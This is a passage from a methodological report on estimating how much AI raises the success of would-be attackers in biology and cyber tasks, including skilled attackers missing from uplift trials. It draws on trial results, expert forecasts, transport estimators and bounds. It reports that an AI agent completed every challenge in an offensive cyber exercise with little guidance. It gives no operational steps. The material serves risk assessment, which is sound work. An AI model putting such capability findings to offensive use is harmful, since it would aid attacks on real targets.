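Because predictions depend so much on the interaction between skill and AI access, evidence about how skill changes uplift is more useful than a closer fit to the novice data. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* seems to offer some, because it reports results for experts as well as novices. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, corresponding to a rise in novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four benchmarks that experts also took, novices with AI did better than the experts.

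The experts worked without AI, so the result doesn't show that AI levels differences in skill. The trial measured how far AI raised novices' scores towards the experts' unaided scores, but not how much the same help would raise the experts' scores. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores may understate what they know.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts averaged 22.2% without it. If AI adds the same number of points for everyone (a constant risk difference), experts with AI would score 45%. A constant odds ratio would put them at 67%, a gain twice as large as the novices'. A constant risk ratio would put them at 120%, which is impossible. A constant odds ratio gave the smallest of the three gains for the hypothetical attacker on the cell-growing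 task, but here it gives a larger gain than a constant risk difference because the experts start well below 50%.

Other results from the trial give indirect, mixed evidence about skill. On a molecular biology benchmark, the best AI model working alone scored 49.2%, experts without AI scored 32.5%, and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Experts had plenty of room to benefit, since copying that model's answers would have raised their score by about 17 points. Novices with AI did much worse than the best model alone, which suggests that knowing how to use AI and when to trust it is valuable.

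On a long virology design task, by contrast, AI made no clear difference (53.4% with it and 58.2% without). The organisers had given both groups the published paper describing the key method, and they suspect this removed the need for AI to find it. If they are right, an attacker who already knows the literature would gain less than a novice on tasks like this. The result is weak evidence because the organisers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and the AI models sometimes refused to help.

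### A cyber trial with two levels of skill

RAND ran a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that gave AI to people at different levels of skill, so it provides some direct evidence of how skill and AI access interact. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that make up a complete attack.

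On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Technical participants presumably had more of those skills already.

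This is the most direct evidence that skill reduces uplift, but it is weak. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, and the RAND team describes the evidence of higher uplift among novices as limited. If the 157 people were split evenly between two skill levels, with success rates near 50%, the 13-point difference between the two uplifts would have a margin of error of about 31 points. The speed comparison is further weakened because it includes only people who finished, and AI access may have changed who finished.

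The pattern also depends on the scale used to measure uplift. Suppose, using invented baselines, that novices completed the easiest chain 20% of the time without AI and 38% with it, and that technical participants completed it 90% of the time without AI. The novices' odds ratio would give technical participants a gain of about 6 points, close to the 5 that RAND observed. The interaction on the log-odds scale would then be almost zero, and technical participants would have gained less only because they had less room to improve. On a harder task where they started at 30%, the same odds ratio would give them a gain of 21 points.

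Results from the two harder chains can't resolve this question, because almost nobody completed them with or without AI. The trial also focused on people less skilled than expert offensive researchers, so applying its results to experts would be another extrapolation.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a similar pattern in a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams with AI agents. Teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The contest did not assign AI to teams at random, and a team's final ranking is a poor measure of its skill beforehand. The ratio can also fall while the gain in percentage points grows. For example, tripling a 10% success rate adds 20 percentage points, while multiplying a 50% rate by 1.69 adds 34.5.

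Newer AI has since changed what these results mean. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the RAND challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs. Using models available in April 2026, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only to deal with stalled programs.

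If an AI system can complete a task for anyone who asks, the chance of success with AI, m(1, x), is close to 100% for every profile, and uplift is about 100% minus the person's chance without AI. On the easiest chain, novices would gain more than technical people. On the two harder chains, where almost everybody had failed, both groups would gain nearly 100 points. An outcome model fitted to the 2025 results would have predicted almost no uplift on those chains for anyone. The challenges had no active defenders, so the gains against a real target could be smaller and could depend more on skill.

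### Whether skilled users would catch wrong advice

The main argument for a positive interaction in biology is that skilled people can tell when an AI model is wrong. A reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND of the Active Site trial supports part of this argument. Rodriguez and colleagues studied the DNA assembly task, on which 12 of the 77 people with AI succeeded. Before the laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them. The trial's original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, so most failures seemed to happen during the laboratory work.

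But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to check each person's final attempt. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces and four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%. Participants' AI models had often given wrong advice at this stage, although it required no manual skill.

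If the 31 people with faulty plans had received correct ones and then done as well in the laboratory as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, and the AI group's success rate would have been 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is generous because people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It still suggests that a person who could spot bad advice would have done considerably better with AI than the average participant.

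An attacker who does better with AI doesn't necessarily gain more from it. Someone who knows enough to reject the wrong pieces of DNA may also know enough to choose the right ones without AI. Skill then raises both m(1, x) and m(0, x), and the difference between them could grow or shrink. The people who gain most from AI may be those who can check a plan but couldn't have written it. In the invented figures below, the chance of success is the chance of a correct plan times the chance of carrying it out.

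| | Correct plan, without and with AI | Success at the bench | Overall success, without and with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% and 48% | 40% | 16% and 19% | 3 points |
| Can check a plan | 50% and 90% | 60% | 30% and 54% | 24 points |
| Can write a plan | 95% and 97% | 90% | 86% and 87% | 2 points |

Uplift rises and then falls as skill increases, so a straight line can't describe it. An analyst who fitted a line to the first two rows would predict a very large gain for the expert. An outcome model with a single interaction term can't represent the pattern either, however skill is scored, as long as more skilled attackers get higher scores.

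Laboratory skill also consists of several abilities. Jia and colleagues estimate that people can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. A technician with excellent manual skills might follow a wrong DNA design without noticing, while a genetics graduate with little bench experience might see the mistake at once. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts could be among the people who can check a plan but not write one, yet they might be scored as novices in a survey of hands-on experience.

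The Active Site trial found no evidence that skill with AI raises uplift. Participants who used the AI models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and the estimated benefit of AI was smaller, though not significantly, for those with more prior experience of language models.

The value of catching an AI's mistakes also depends on how many it makes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Novices should therefore lose less to wrong advice, which should shrink the advantage of being able to check it. But people would still need to carry out the laboratory work, and a correct plan is more useful to someone practised at it. An interaction between skill and AI access measured with mid-2025 models could therefore have the wrong size or sign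 for a current model, even if the trial had enrolled skilled people.

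## Narrowing the question or adding outside knowledge

Trial data from novices can't show how skill changes the effect of AI, so an analyst who wants a figure for all attackers must either ask a narrower question or use outside evidence. Zivich and colleagues compare three ways to do this in their study of sexual-health testing. The analyst can exclude people unlike the trial participants from the target population, ignore the trait that sets them apart, or fill the gap with a simulation model built from outside knowledge.

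### A trial of men and a clinic that is mostly women

Zivich and colleagues used data from GetTested, a trial that texted 2,063 people and randomly offered them either a home test kit for sexually transmitted infections, which they could order online, or walk-in testing. The outcome was taking any test within six weeks. Zivich and colleagues removed the women from the data, which left 1,016 men. Of the men offered a kit, 53% took a test, compared with 21% of those offered walk-in testing.

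They then simulated a clinic with 1,000 patients, 57% of them women, and asked how much offering kits would raise testing there. Because they still had the women's results, they could check each answer against an estimate from the full data.

Dropping women from the target changes the question to how much the offer would help the clinic's men. The trial can answer that, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women. If the kits also work for women, a clinic that offers them only to men because the evidence covers only men will deprive women of that benefit.

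Dropping gender from the profile keeps the original question but assumes that men and women of the same age gain equally, even though the analyst included gender because it might affect the gain.

Both approaches overestimated the benefit because offering kits increased testing more among men than among women. Their estimates were similar because the clinic's men and women had the same mix of ages.

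### Combining the trial with a simulation model

The third approach keeps both the original question and the troublesome trait. In a slightly simplified form, the model for the clinic is

log-odds of taking a test = α₀ + α₁ × kit + α₂ × age + β₀ × woman + β₁ × kit × woman.

The trial's data on men provide the α's, but the β's have to come from outside the trial. β₀ is the difference between women's and men's log-odds of testing when both receive the walk-in offer, and β₁ is the difference in how much the kit offer raises those log-odds. As with any outcome model, the estimate is then the average difference between patients' predicted chances of testing with and without the kit offer.

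The part that comes from outside knowledge can also be more elaborate. Zivich and colleagues suggest simulating the steps a woman would take, such as reading the text and then either ordering a kit or travelling to a clinic.

The analyst doesn't know the β's exactly, so the method uses a Monte Carlo procedure, which repeats the calculation with many random draws:

1. Fit the α's to the trial data, and choose a probability distribution for the β's that reflects the outside evidence.
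2. Draw one set of α's from a normal distribution that describes their statistical uncertainty, and one set of β's from the chosen distribution.
3. Draw a new sample of patients from the clinic's records, allowing the same patient to appear more than once.
4. Calculate the average effect for that sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (Zivich and colleagues recommend at least 100,000), then report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

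Step 3 needs to change for attackers because nobody has a sample of them to draw from. The analyst could instead pick a different version of the threat model each time, so that the final range also reflects uncertainty about how many attackers are missing.

Zivich and colleagues also give a weighting version. Its β's compare the average woman with the average man, while those in the equation above compare women and men of the same age. This version can be easier to use because published studies more often report overall averages. Confusing the two kinds of β can bias the result, but in the testing example they were close (−0.63 and −0.69 for the kit's effect), and swapping them made little difference.

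### Why leaving people out can also be an assumption

Restricting the analysis is simpler than adding a simulation model full of guesses, but it still makes a strong assumption. As Zivich and colleagues write, "complexity of implementation is often confused with strength of assumptions." If β₀ and β₁ are both exactly zero, the combined model predicts the same results for women as for men of the same age, and its answer matches those of the two restrictions. Each restriction is therefore equivalent to a simulation model whose contribution the analyst has fixed at zero with complete certainty. Someone who knows little about how women respond should prefer a wide range of values around zero.

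This is a strong argument against dropping the trait, since that always assumes equal effects. It is weaker against dropping the missing people, because an analyst who reports an effect only for men assumes nothing about women. Applying the men's figure to the whole clinic does assume equal effects, and readers are likely to apply it that way if they have no other figure.

### How accurate the outside information has to be

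Zivich and colleagues tried several sets of β's on the GetTested data. When they fixed both β's at zero, the combined model overestimated the benefit as much as the restrictions did. A vague distribution centred on zero, in which values from −1 to 1 were equally likely and values out to ±2 were possible, gave a much less precise estimate that still favoured the kits. Accurate β's, which they took from the full data including women, gave almost the same estimate as those data. When they reversed the signs of the accurate β's, the model overestimated the benefit.

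The following rough calculation ignores age. The kit offer raised testing by 32 percentage points among men. With the accurate β's, the estimated gain is about 16 points among women, and the clinic's average is about 23. With the reversed β's, the estimated gain is about 47 points among women, and the average is about 41.

They also ran 2,000 simulations of the problem, in which two thirds of the clinic's patients were women and the true effect was 21.7 points.

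| Approach | Average error | Average width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop women from the target | +10.6 points | 11 points | 4% |
| Drop gender from the profile | +10.6 points | 11 points | 4% |
| Combined model, β's fixed at zero | +10.5 points | 11 points | 4% |
| Combined model, vague β's | +7.8 points | 43 points | 100% |
| Combined model, accurate β's | −0.2 points | 17 points | 98% |
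| Combined model, reversed β's | +20.5 points | 16 points | 0% |

Wrong information led to about twice as much error as ignoring the problem. The interval's width didn't indicate this error, because it was as narrow with the reversed β's as with the accurate ones. The vague β's were safer, but they produced an interval 43 points wide, which is of limited use when the true effect is 21.7.

More data on men wouldn't have improved the estimates that used the restrictions. The intervals contained the true effect 4% of the time when the simulated trial had 1,000 men and 28% of the time when it had 500, but only because the smaller trial's intervals were wider.

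The accurate β's came from a second simulated trial of 2,000 people like the clinic's own patients, including women. Anyone with such a trial could estimate the effect directly from it. The simulation shows that the method combines good information correctly, but not that analysts will have such information. Using a trial in an older population instead worked just as well, so the information can be slightly inaccurate. *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research* (2025), which applies the same approach to missing blood-pressure readings, concludes that without accurate outside information the method can only serve as a sensitivity analysis, a way of seeing how the answer changes under different assumptions.

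### Gaps in a trait measured on a scale

Laboratory experience is a matter of degree, so a trial that caps it leaves a gap in the data above the cap. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, extend the combined model to gaps of this kind. They use the trial to estimate how the effect changes up to the cap, and outside information to specify how that trend changes above it. Extrapolating the trial's trend is the special case in which the analyst is certain that the trend doesn't change.

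In the simulated HIV study described earlier, which enrolled nobody above a score of 300, extrapolation was off by about 1% when the trend continued past that point, and 95% of its intervals contained the true effect. When the trend flattened, extrapolation overestimated the effect by 22%, and only 7% of its intervals contained the true effect. In that case, the combined model was off by about 1% when given accurate information. With vague information centred on the trend continuing unchanged, it was as biased as extrapolation, but its intervals were wide enough to contain the true effect 95% of the time.

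*Comparing the performance of estimators for transporting trial treatment effects* (2026) similarly reports that none of the standard methods, including those that combine weighting with an outcome model, was reliable when the trial had structural gaps and the outcome was nonlinear.

Zivich and colleagues also applied the method to a real trial, which compared two-drug and one-drug treatment for HIV. They wanted to estimate the effect on immune-cell counts among 1,932 women in a separate American study. Of these women, 71% had starting counts within the range seen in the trial, 20% had lower counts than any woman in the trial, and 9% had higher ones. Among the women within the range, two drugs raised the count by an estimated 78 cells per cubic millimetre.

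For the rest, they used small drug studies from the same period to set a range instead of a distribution. They assumed that the effect was between −20 and 150 cells for women with low counts, and between −20 and 100 for women with high ones. The average is then between

0.71 × 78 + 0.29 × (−20) ≈ 50 and 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94.

With statistical uncertainty included, the range was 23 to 120, so two drugs still looked better. Extrapolation gave 51 cells, with an interval from −47 to 150 that included serious harm. The combined method did better because researchers had already tested similar drug combinations on patients with low counts and understood how the drugs worked. Analysts know much less about how skilled attackers would use AI.

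### The three approaches applied to partly skilled attackers

Suppose that 70% of attackers are novices like those in the Active Site trial, and 30% have more practice than its rules allowed. AI raised the participants' success rate on the cell-growing task by about 14 points. As in the earlier outcome-model example, assume that the partly skilled attackers succeed 80% of the time without AI, and that b₃ is the unknown interaction between skill and AI. The 70%, 30% and 80% figures are invented.

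| Approach | Average uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the partly skilled from the target | 14 points | How much would AI help the novice attackers? |
| Drop skill from the profile | 14 points | How much would AI help all attackers, if skill made no difference to the gain? |
| Add outside information | 7 to 14 points, for b₃ from −1 to 1 | How much would AI help all attackers, if the outside information is right? |

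The first two approaches give the same number but answer different questions, so readers can easily confuse them. If a company's safety framework sets a threshold for novices only, the first question may be the right one. But a company can't release a model only to novice attackers, the way a clinic can offer test kits only to men. If it treats low novice uplift as a reason to release a model, it has also made a decision about partly skilled attackers.

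Restricting the analysis gives the highest figures in the table because partly skilled attackers have little room to improve on this task. On other tasks it can give a lower figure, so it isn't always the more cautious choice. In the earlier invented example of a five-step task, AI raises the chance of finishing by 0.8 percentage points for novices and 16 for partly skilled people. If 30% of attackers are partly skilled, the average increase is 5.4 points, but both restrictions would give 0.8.

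The value of the third approach depends on how tightly the outside information constrains b₃. If b₃ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the average uplift on the cell-growing task is between 1 and 15 points, even with unlimited data on novices. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the range narrows to between 10 and 13 points. For comparison, the equivalent term for women had a standard error of 0.22 in the full GetTested data, which covered about 2,000 people.

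### Evidence from skilled users

The most useful outside evidence would be a separate trial of partly skilled people, even a small one. If 100 of them attempted the cell-growing task, half with AI, and succeeded at about the rates assumed above, the trial would estimate their uplift to within about 14 points. Partly skilled people make up 30% of the attackers in this example, so this would add only about 4 points of uncertainty to the overall average. The analyst would still have to assume that these volunteers gain as much from AI as similarly skilled attackers.

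An analyst might also use data on skilled people who already use AI. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) presents a method for filling structural gaps with outcomes from a large observational dataset, where treatment wasn't randomly assigned. The method uses the trial to correct bias in the larger dataset, and works only if that correction also holds for people outside the trial. For uplift, the dataset would need to record how skilled people did at comparable laboratory work with and without AI. An AI company's chat logs wouldn't be enough, because they show what people asked but not whether their experiments worked or what they would have achieved without help.

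AI models' scores on tests of expert knowledge are much easier to obtain than trial results. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This suggests that even specialists could learn something from AI. But participants in the Active Site trial had access to o3, and their results show that a model's high score doesn't necessarily mean its users will be more successful.

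Evidence from one task may not apply to another, even for the same kind of user. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices' average score on one coding task rose from 0.17 without AI to 0.78 with it, but AI brought no clear gain on the long virology task. If uplift differs that much between tasks for novices, a study of skilled people writing code is weak evidence of how much AI would help skilled people grow cells.

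### Building an estimate from the steps of an attack

When nobody has studied the missing attackers on the whole task, analysts can split it into steps and estimate how AI changes each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine kinds of cyberattack, by attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. They describe each attack using a standard catalogue of 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every included tactic succeeds, so its chance of success is

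P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁),

where each term is the chance of completing a step after completing the one before. The models also estimate the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they do. Those matter for total risk, but only the chance of success corresponds to uplift as defined here.

Splitting an attack into steps makes disagreements easier to locate, and there may be data on some steps even when there is none on the whole attack. But errors multiply across the steps. If an analyst overestimates AI's proportional benefit by 10% on each of ten steps, the estimated benefit for the whole attack is about 2.6 times the true value.

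The Active Site trial gives another reason for caution. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps. For 21 of them, more people in the AI group completed the step, but slightly fewer completed the core sequence. So few people completed the sequence that chance could explain the difference. Still, an analyst who saw only the results for the intermediate steps would probably have predicted that more people would complete the sequence with AI.

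To fill in the numbers, Murray and colleagues started from historical data on attacks without significant AI help. They then asked experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular problems from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

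This took about 50 estimates per expert for one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small business. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

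The human experts didn't always seem to know how uncertain they should be. Someone whose estimates are far from everyone else's has reason to give wider ranges, but the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average averaged only 0.38, varying from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave the same estimates no matter how difficult the problems the AI could solve.

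The models show no consistent tendency for AI to help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more. This finding is directly relevant to partly skilled attackers, but it is weak evidence because simulated experts produced the numbers for eight of the nine models, and the models differ in target and method as well as attacker skill. Murray and colleagues say nobody should yet use the exact figures for decisions.

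They also explain that they relied on expert judgment because uplift trials are expensive and nobody could run a realistic one with top state hackers attacking espionage targets. For such attackers, there will never be trial results to check the experts' answers against.

Their way of combining experts would also suit the Monte Carlo procedure for attackers. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every quantity from that person's ranges. This preserves disagreement that averaging would hide. If half the experts thought skill increases uplift and half thought it reduces uplift, averaging their answers would show no effect of skill, which none of them believed.

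### How well experts predicted the Active Site results

The Active Site trial allows a rare comparison between experts' judgments of uplift and a measured result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results were known. The 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) predicted what share of each trial group would complete the core sequence. The table gives their median predictions, and the last column is the difference between the medians.

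| | Internet only | With AI | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1 point |

All three groups of predictions overestimated novices' performance, with and without AI. The uplifts they implied were all above the trial's 95% interval of −10 to 7 points, though the superforecasters' was only just above it. The trial's organisers had been even more optimistic when they planned its size. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments.

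An error of this size would matter in a combined model. If novices had made up 30% of the attackers but were missing from the data, and the analyst had used the forecasters' figure of 15 points for them, the overall average would have been about 5 points too high.

The predictions from all 77 forecasters imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, while the virologists' predictions imply a ratio of 1.33. Hong and colleagues' model of all five tasks estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists were the furthest off about how often novices would succeed, but their implied ratio was close to the model's central estimate. The interval is too wide to show that they judged AI's effect better than the others did. Still, experts can be wrong about the success rate without being equally wrong about AI's effect, so analysts should ask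 them separately about success without AI and about the change AI makes.

These forecasts are only one test, and 77 people who share a mistaken belief about laboratory work don't provide 77 independent checks. The differences between the groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant. An analyst also can't use the direction of the error to correct a forecast about someone else, because experts who overestimate what novices can do with AI might overestimate, underestimate or correctly judge what a partly skilled person can do.

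Once forecasters knew the results, they agreed much more closely. Their median prediction for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and half of the predictions were between 6% and 7.5%. That range seems too narrow. Newer models no longer make several of the errors that held participants back, and forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI models' benchmark scores would rise. The agreement probably comes more from everybody having seen the same result than from good evidence about newer models.

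Surveys about overall risk are harder to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how AI capabilities would change that risk. Their answers include beliefs about how many people would attempt an attack and how well safeguards would work, so an analyst can't isolate the uplift for a partly skilled attacker.

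Weighting experts by how well they predicted the Active Site trial would favour people who are good at forecasting over those who know most about skilled laboratory work. Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Virologists may well judge trained people better than they judge novices, but results from novices can't show whether they do.

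## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for missing attackers

An analyst who has no trustworthy information about missing attackers can report a range for average uplift instead of a single number. The ends of the range, called bounds, are the lowest and highest values that fit both the trial's results and a stated assumption. A sensitivity analysis finds how much the missing attackers would have to differ from the trial's participants to overturn a conclusion.

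The cell-growing task will serve as an example throughout. Suppose that covered attackers gain the same 13.6 points as the trial's participants, whose success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it. Suppose also that 60% of attackers are missing because they have more laboratory practice than the trial allowed. The 60% is invented. Whatever the missing attackers gain, the covered ones contribute 0.4 × 13.6 = 5.4 points to the average, so

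average uplift = 5.4 + 0.6 × U,

where U is the missing attackers' average uplift.

### Bounds with no assumptions about the missing attackers

U can't be lower than −100 points, which would mean that every missing attacker succeeds without AI and fails with it, or higher than +100 points, which would mean the reverse. The average for all attackers is therefore between 5.4 − 60 and 5.4 + 60, or about −55 to 65 points.

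*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) develops bounds of this kind for comparisons of treated and untreated people. It traces the idea to Charles Manski and James Robins, who independently derived worst-case bounds around 1990 for studies in which the two groups might differ in unmeasured ways. Those bounds always include zero, so they can never show whether a treatment helps or harms. The 2025 paper assumes that the comparison is sound wherever the data overlap and applies the worst case only elsewhere, so its bounds can exclude zero if few people are missing. In the cell-growing example, the lower bound is above zero only if fewer than 12% of attackers are missing.

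In their setting, the width of the range equals the share of people outside the overlap, because a patient who could never receive a drug still provides a result without it. For missing attackers, the width is twice that share, or 120 points here, because an uplift trial has no results for them either with or without AI.

The method of Susmann and colleagues also lets the analyst treat people as missing when there is little data on them. This widens the bounds but removes the least precise part of the estimate, and the confidence intervals remain valid even when the analyst picks the narrowest. The wider bounds outweigh the gain in precision when a thinly covered group is large. In the earlier invented trial, ten extremist novices represented half of all attackers. Moving them to the missing group would raise the missing share from 30% to 80% and widen the worst-case range from 60 points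 to 160.

### Ruling out harm and using the success rate without AI

A range of 120 points is too wide to guide most decisions, but modest assumptions shrink it considerably.

| Assumption about the missing attackers | Their uplift | Average for all attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −100 to 100 | −55 to 65 |
| AI doesn't lower their success | 0 to 100 | 5 to 65 |
| They succeed at least as often as participants, with AI and without | −31 to 45 | −13 to 32 |
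| They succeed 80% of the time without AI | −80 to 20 | −43 to 17 |
| AI doesn't lower their success, and they succeed 80% of the time without it | 0 to 20 | 5 to 17 |

The assumption that AI never lowers success is a monotonicity assumption, meaning that the effect goes in only one direction. It needs to hold only on average, so AI could mislead some missing attackers if it helped others enough to compensate. The assumption could still fail, because wrong advice could leave a skilled person worse off. In the earlier outcome model with an interaction of −1, AI lowered a skilled attacker's success by 8 points. If it did the same to the missing attackers, the bottom of the range would fall from 5 points to less than 1.

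Monotonicity can also apply to a trait. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) gives the example of a medical outcome that can only get worse as a patient's risk score rises. For attackers, the equivalent assumption is that people with more practice succeed at least as often as novices, whether or not they have AI. This is easier to believe than that AI never hurts. It lowers the top of the range from 65 to 32 points, because people who already succeed at least 55% of the time can gain at most 45 points.

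For risk assessment, the top of the range usually matters more than the bottom. Knowing the success rate without AI lowers the top to 17 points, while ruling out harm leaves it unchanged. That rate is also easier to learn than uplift, because measuring it doesn't require giving skilled people AI. Records from a teaching laboratory might be enough, provided the students attempted a similar task under similar conditions. Even knowing only that the rate was at least 50% would lower the top of the range to 35 points.

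The success rate is informative here because the task is fairly easy for skilled people. However, few participants completed the trial's core sequence, and the estimated uplift across participants was about −1 point. If skilled attackers completed the sequence 20% of the time without AI, and AI didn't lower their success rate, the average uplift for all attackers could be from about −1 to 47 points. Simple bounds are therefore widest on the difficult tasks that most resemble a real attack.

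All these ranges leave out the uncertainty in the 13.6-point estimate, for which Hong and colleagues report a 95% interval of −2 to 28 points. Including it widens the final range in the table, 5 to 17 points, to about −1 to 23. A larger trial of novices would remove most of that extra width, but the 12 points of width that come from not knowing U would remain.

### Letting success change only gradually

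The bounds so far ignore how different the missing attackers are from the participants. They allow the same range of uplift for someone with three weeks' practice as for someone with ten years'. Smoothness bounds, also called Lipschitz bounds, assume instead that people with similar profiles have similar chances of success. For any two profiles x and x′,

|m(1, x) − m(1, x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′) and |m(0, x) − m(0, x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

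As before, m(1, x) and m(0, x) are the chances of success with and without AI. The distance between the profiles is d, and L is the most that either chance can change per unit of distance.

Take an attacker at distance d from a participant whose chances are known. With AI, the attacker's chance of success could be up to Ld higher than the participant's, and without AI it could be up to Ld lower. The attacker's uplift could then be 2Ld higher than the participant's, and by the same reasoning it could be 2Ld lower. If the missing attackers are a distance d away on average, the uncertainty about the average for all attackers is

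± 2 × L × p × d.

King and Zeng's theorem about competing models uses similar arithmetic, but a smoothness bound needs no fitted equation outside the data.

The table gives distance in standard deviations of scores on the trial's laboratory experience survey, where one standard deviation is about five points. For simplicity, it assumes that every missing attacker is the same distance from participants with the trial's average success rates.

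| L, in points per standard deviation | Average uplift if the missing are 1 away | Average uplift if the missing are 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 to 16 points | 6 to 21 points |
| 5 | 8 to 20 points | −4 to 32 points |
| 10 | 2 to 26 points | −22 to 50 points |
| 15 | −4 to 32 points | −40 to 59 points |

As L grows, the range approaches the worst case of −55 to 65.

Each participant, or each profile for which the trial gives a reliable estimate, limits what an attacker's success rate could be. The tightest bound combines all these limits. Khan and colleagues proved that the lowest possible success rate for a missing profile x is simply the largest value of

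m(a, xⱼ) − L × d(x, xⱼ)

among the participants j, where a is 1 with AI and 0 without it. Missing people never tighten the bounds on each other, so a computer can work out each attacker's range separately, even with thousands of profiles.

Their paper is about off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new decision rule would perform from data gathered under an old one. The newest work on smoothness bounds comes from a related problem. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that change everyone's exposure to something, such as cutting pesticide exposure by 20%, when the change would create combinations of exposures that nobody in the data has. It uses only the nearest well-supported combination as an anchor. This gives a somewhat wider range than combining every anchor, but the width is easy to interpret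 because it depends only on L and the distance to the anchor.

Koo and colleagues measure distance only along continuous traits, such as age, and require an anchor to match the missing person on every categorical trait. The bounds can therefore be informative about an attacker with six weeks' practice, because practice is continuous. If the profile includes the intention to cause mass harm as a yes-or-no trait, no participant can serve as an anchor for any attacker. The analyst would have to invent a distance between volunteers and attackers, and no trial data would constrain it.

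### How to choose L

Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, argue against committing to one value of L. They raise it until the conclusion fails, then ask whether the outcome could plausibly change that fast. In the cell-growing example, the lower bound reaches zero at

L = 13.6 / (2 × 0.6 × d).

This is 11 points per standard deviation if the missing attackers are one standard deviation away, and about 4 if they are three away.

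To judge whether such a value is plausible, Ma and colleagues fit a model where the data overlap and calculate how steeply its predictions change between pairs of people. They use a high percentile of these slopes rather than the maximum, which may reflect noise. The choice of percentile can greatly affect the result. In their simulated example, moving from the 80th percentile to the 95th raised L from about 5 to 14.

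Ma and colleagues tested the method on 539 people from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed workers bonuses for finding a job. They resampled the data so that the people with the most extreme estimated effects rarely appeared in the treated group. A standard method that drops such people overestimated the effect, and its interval did not contain the true value. The smoothness interval for the dropped people contained their true effect, even with L at the 80th percentile. Where the data are good, Ma and colleagues keep the usual confidence interval. Adding its lower and upper ends to those of the smoothness interval gives a valid 95% interval for everyone if both intervals are calculated at 97.5%.

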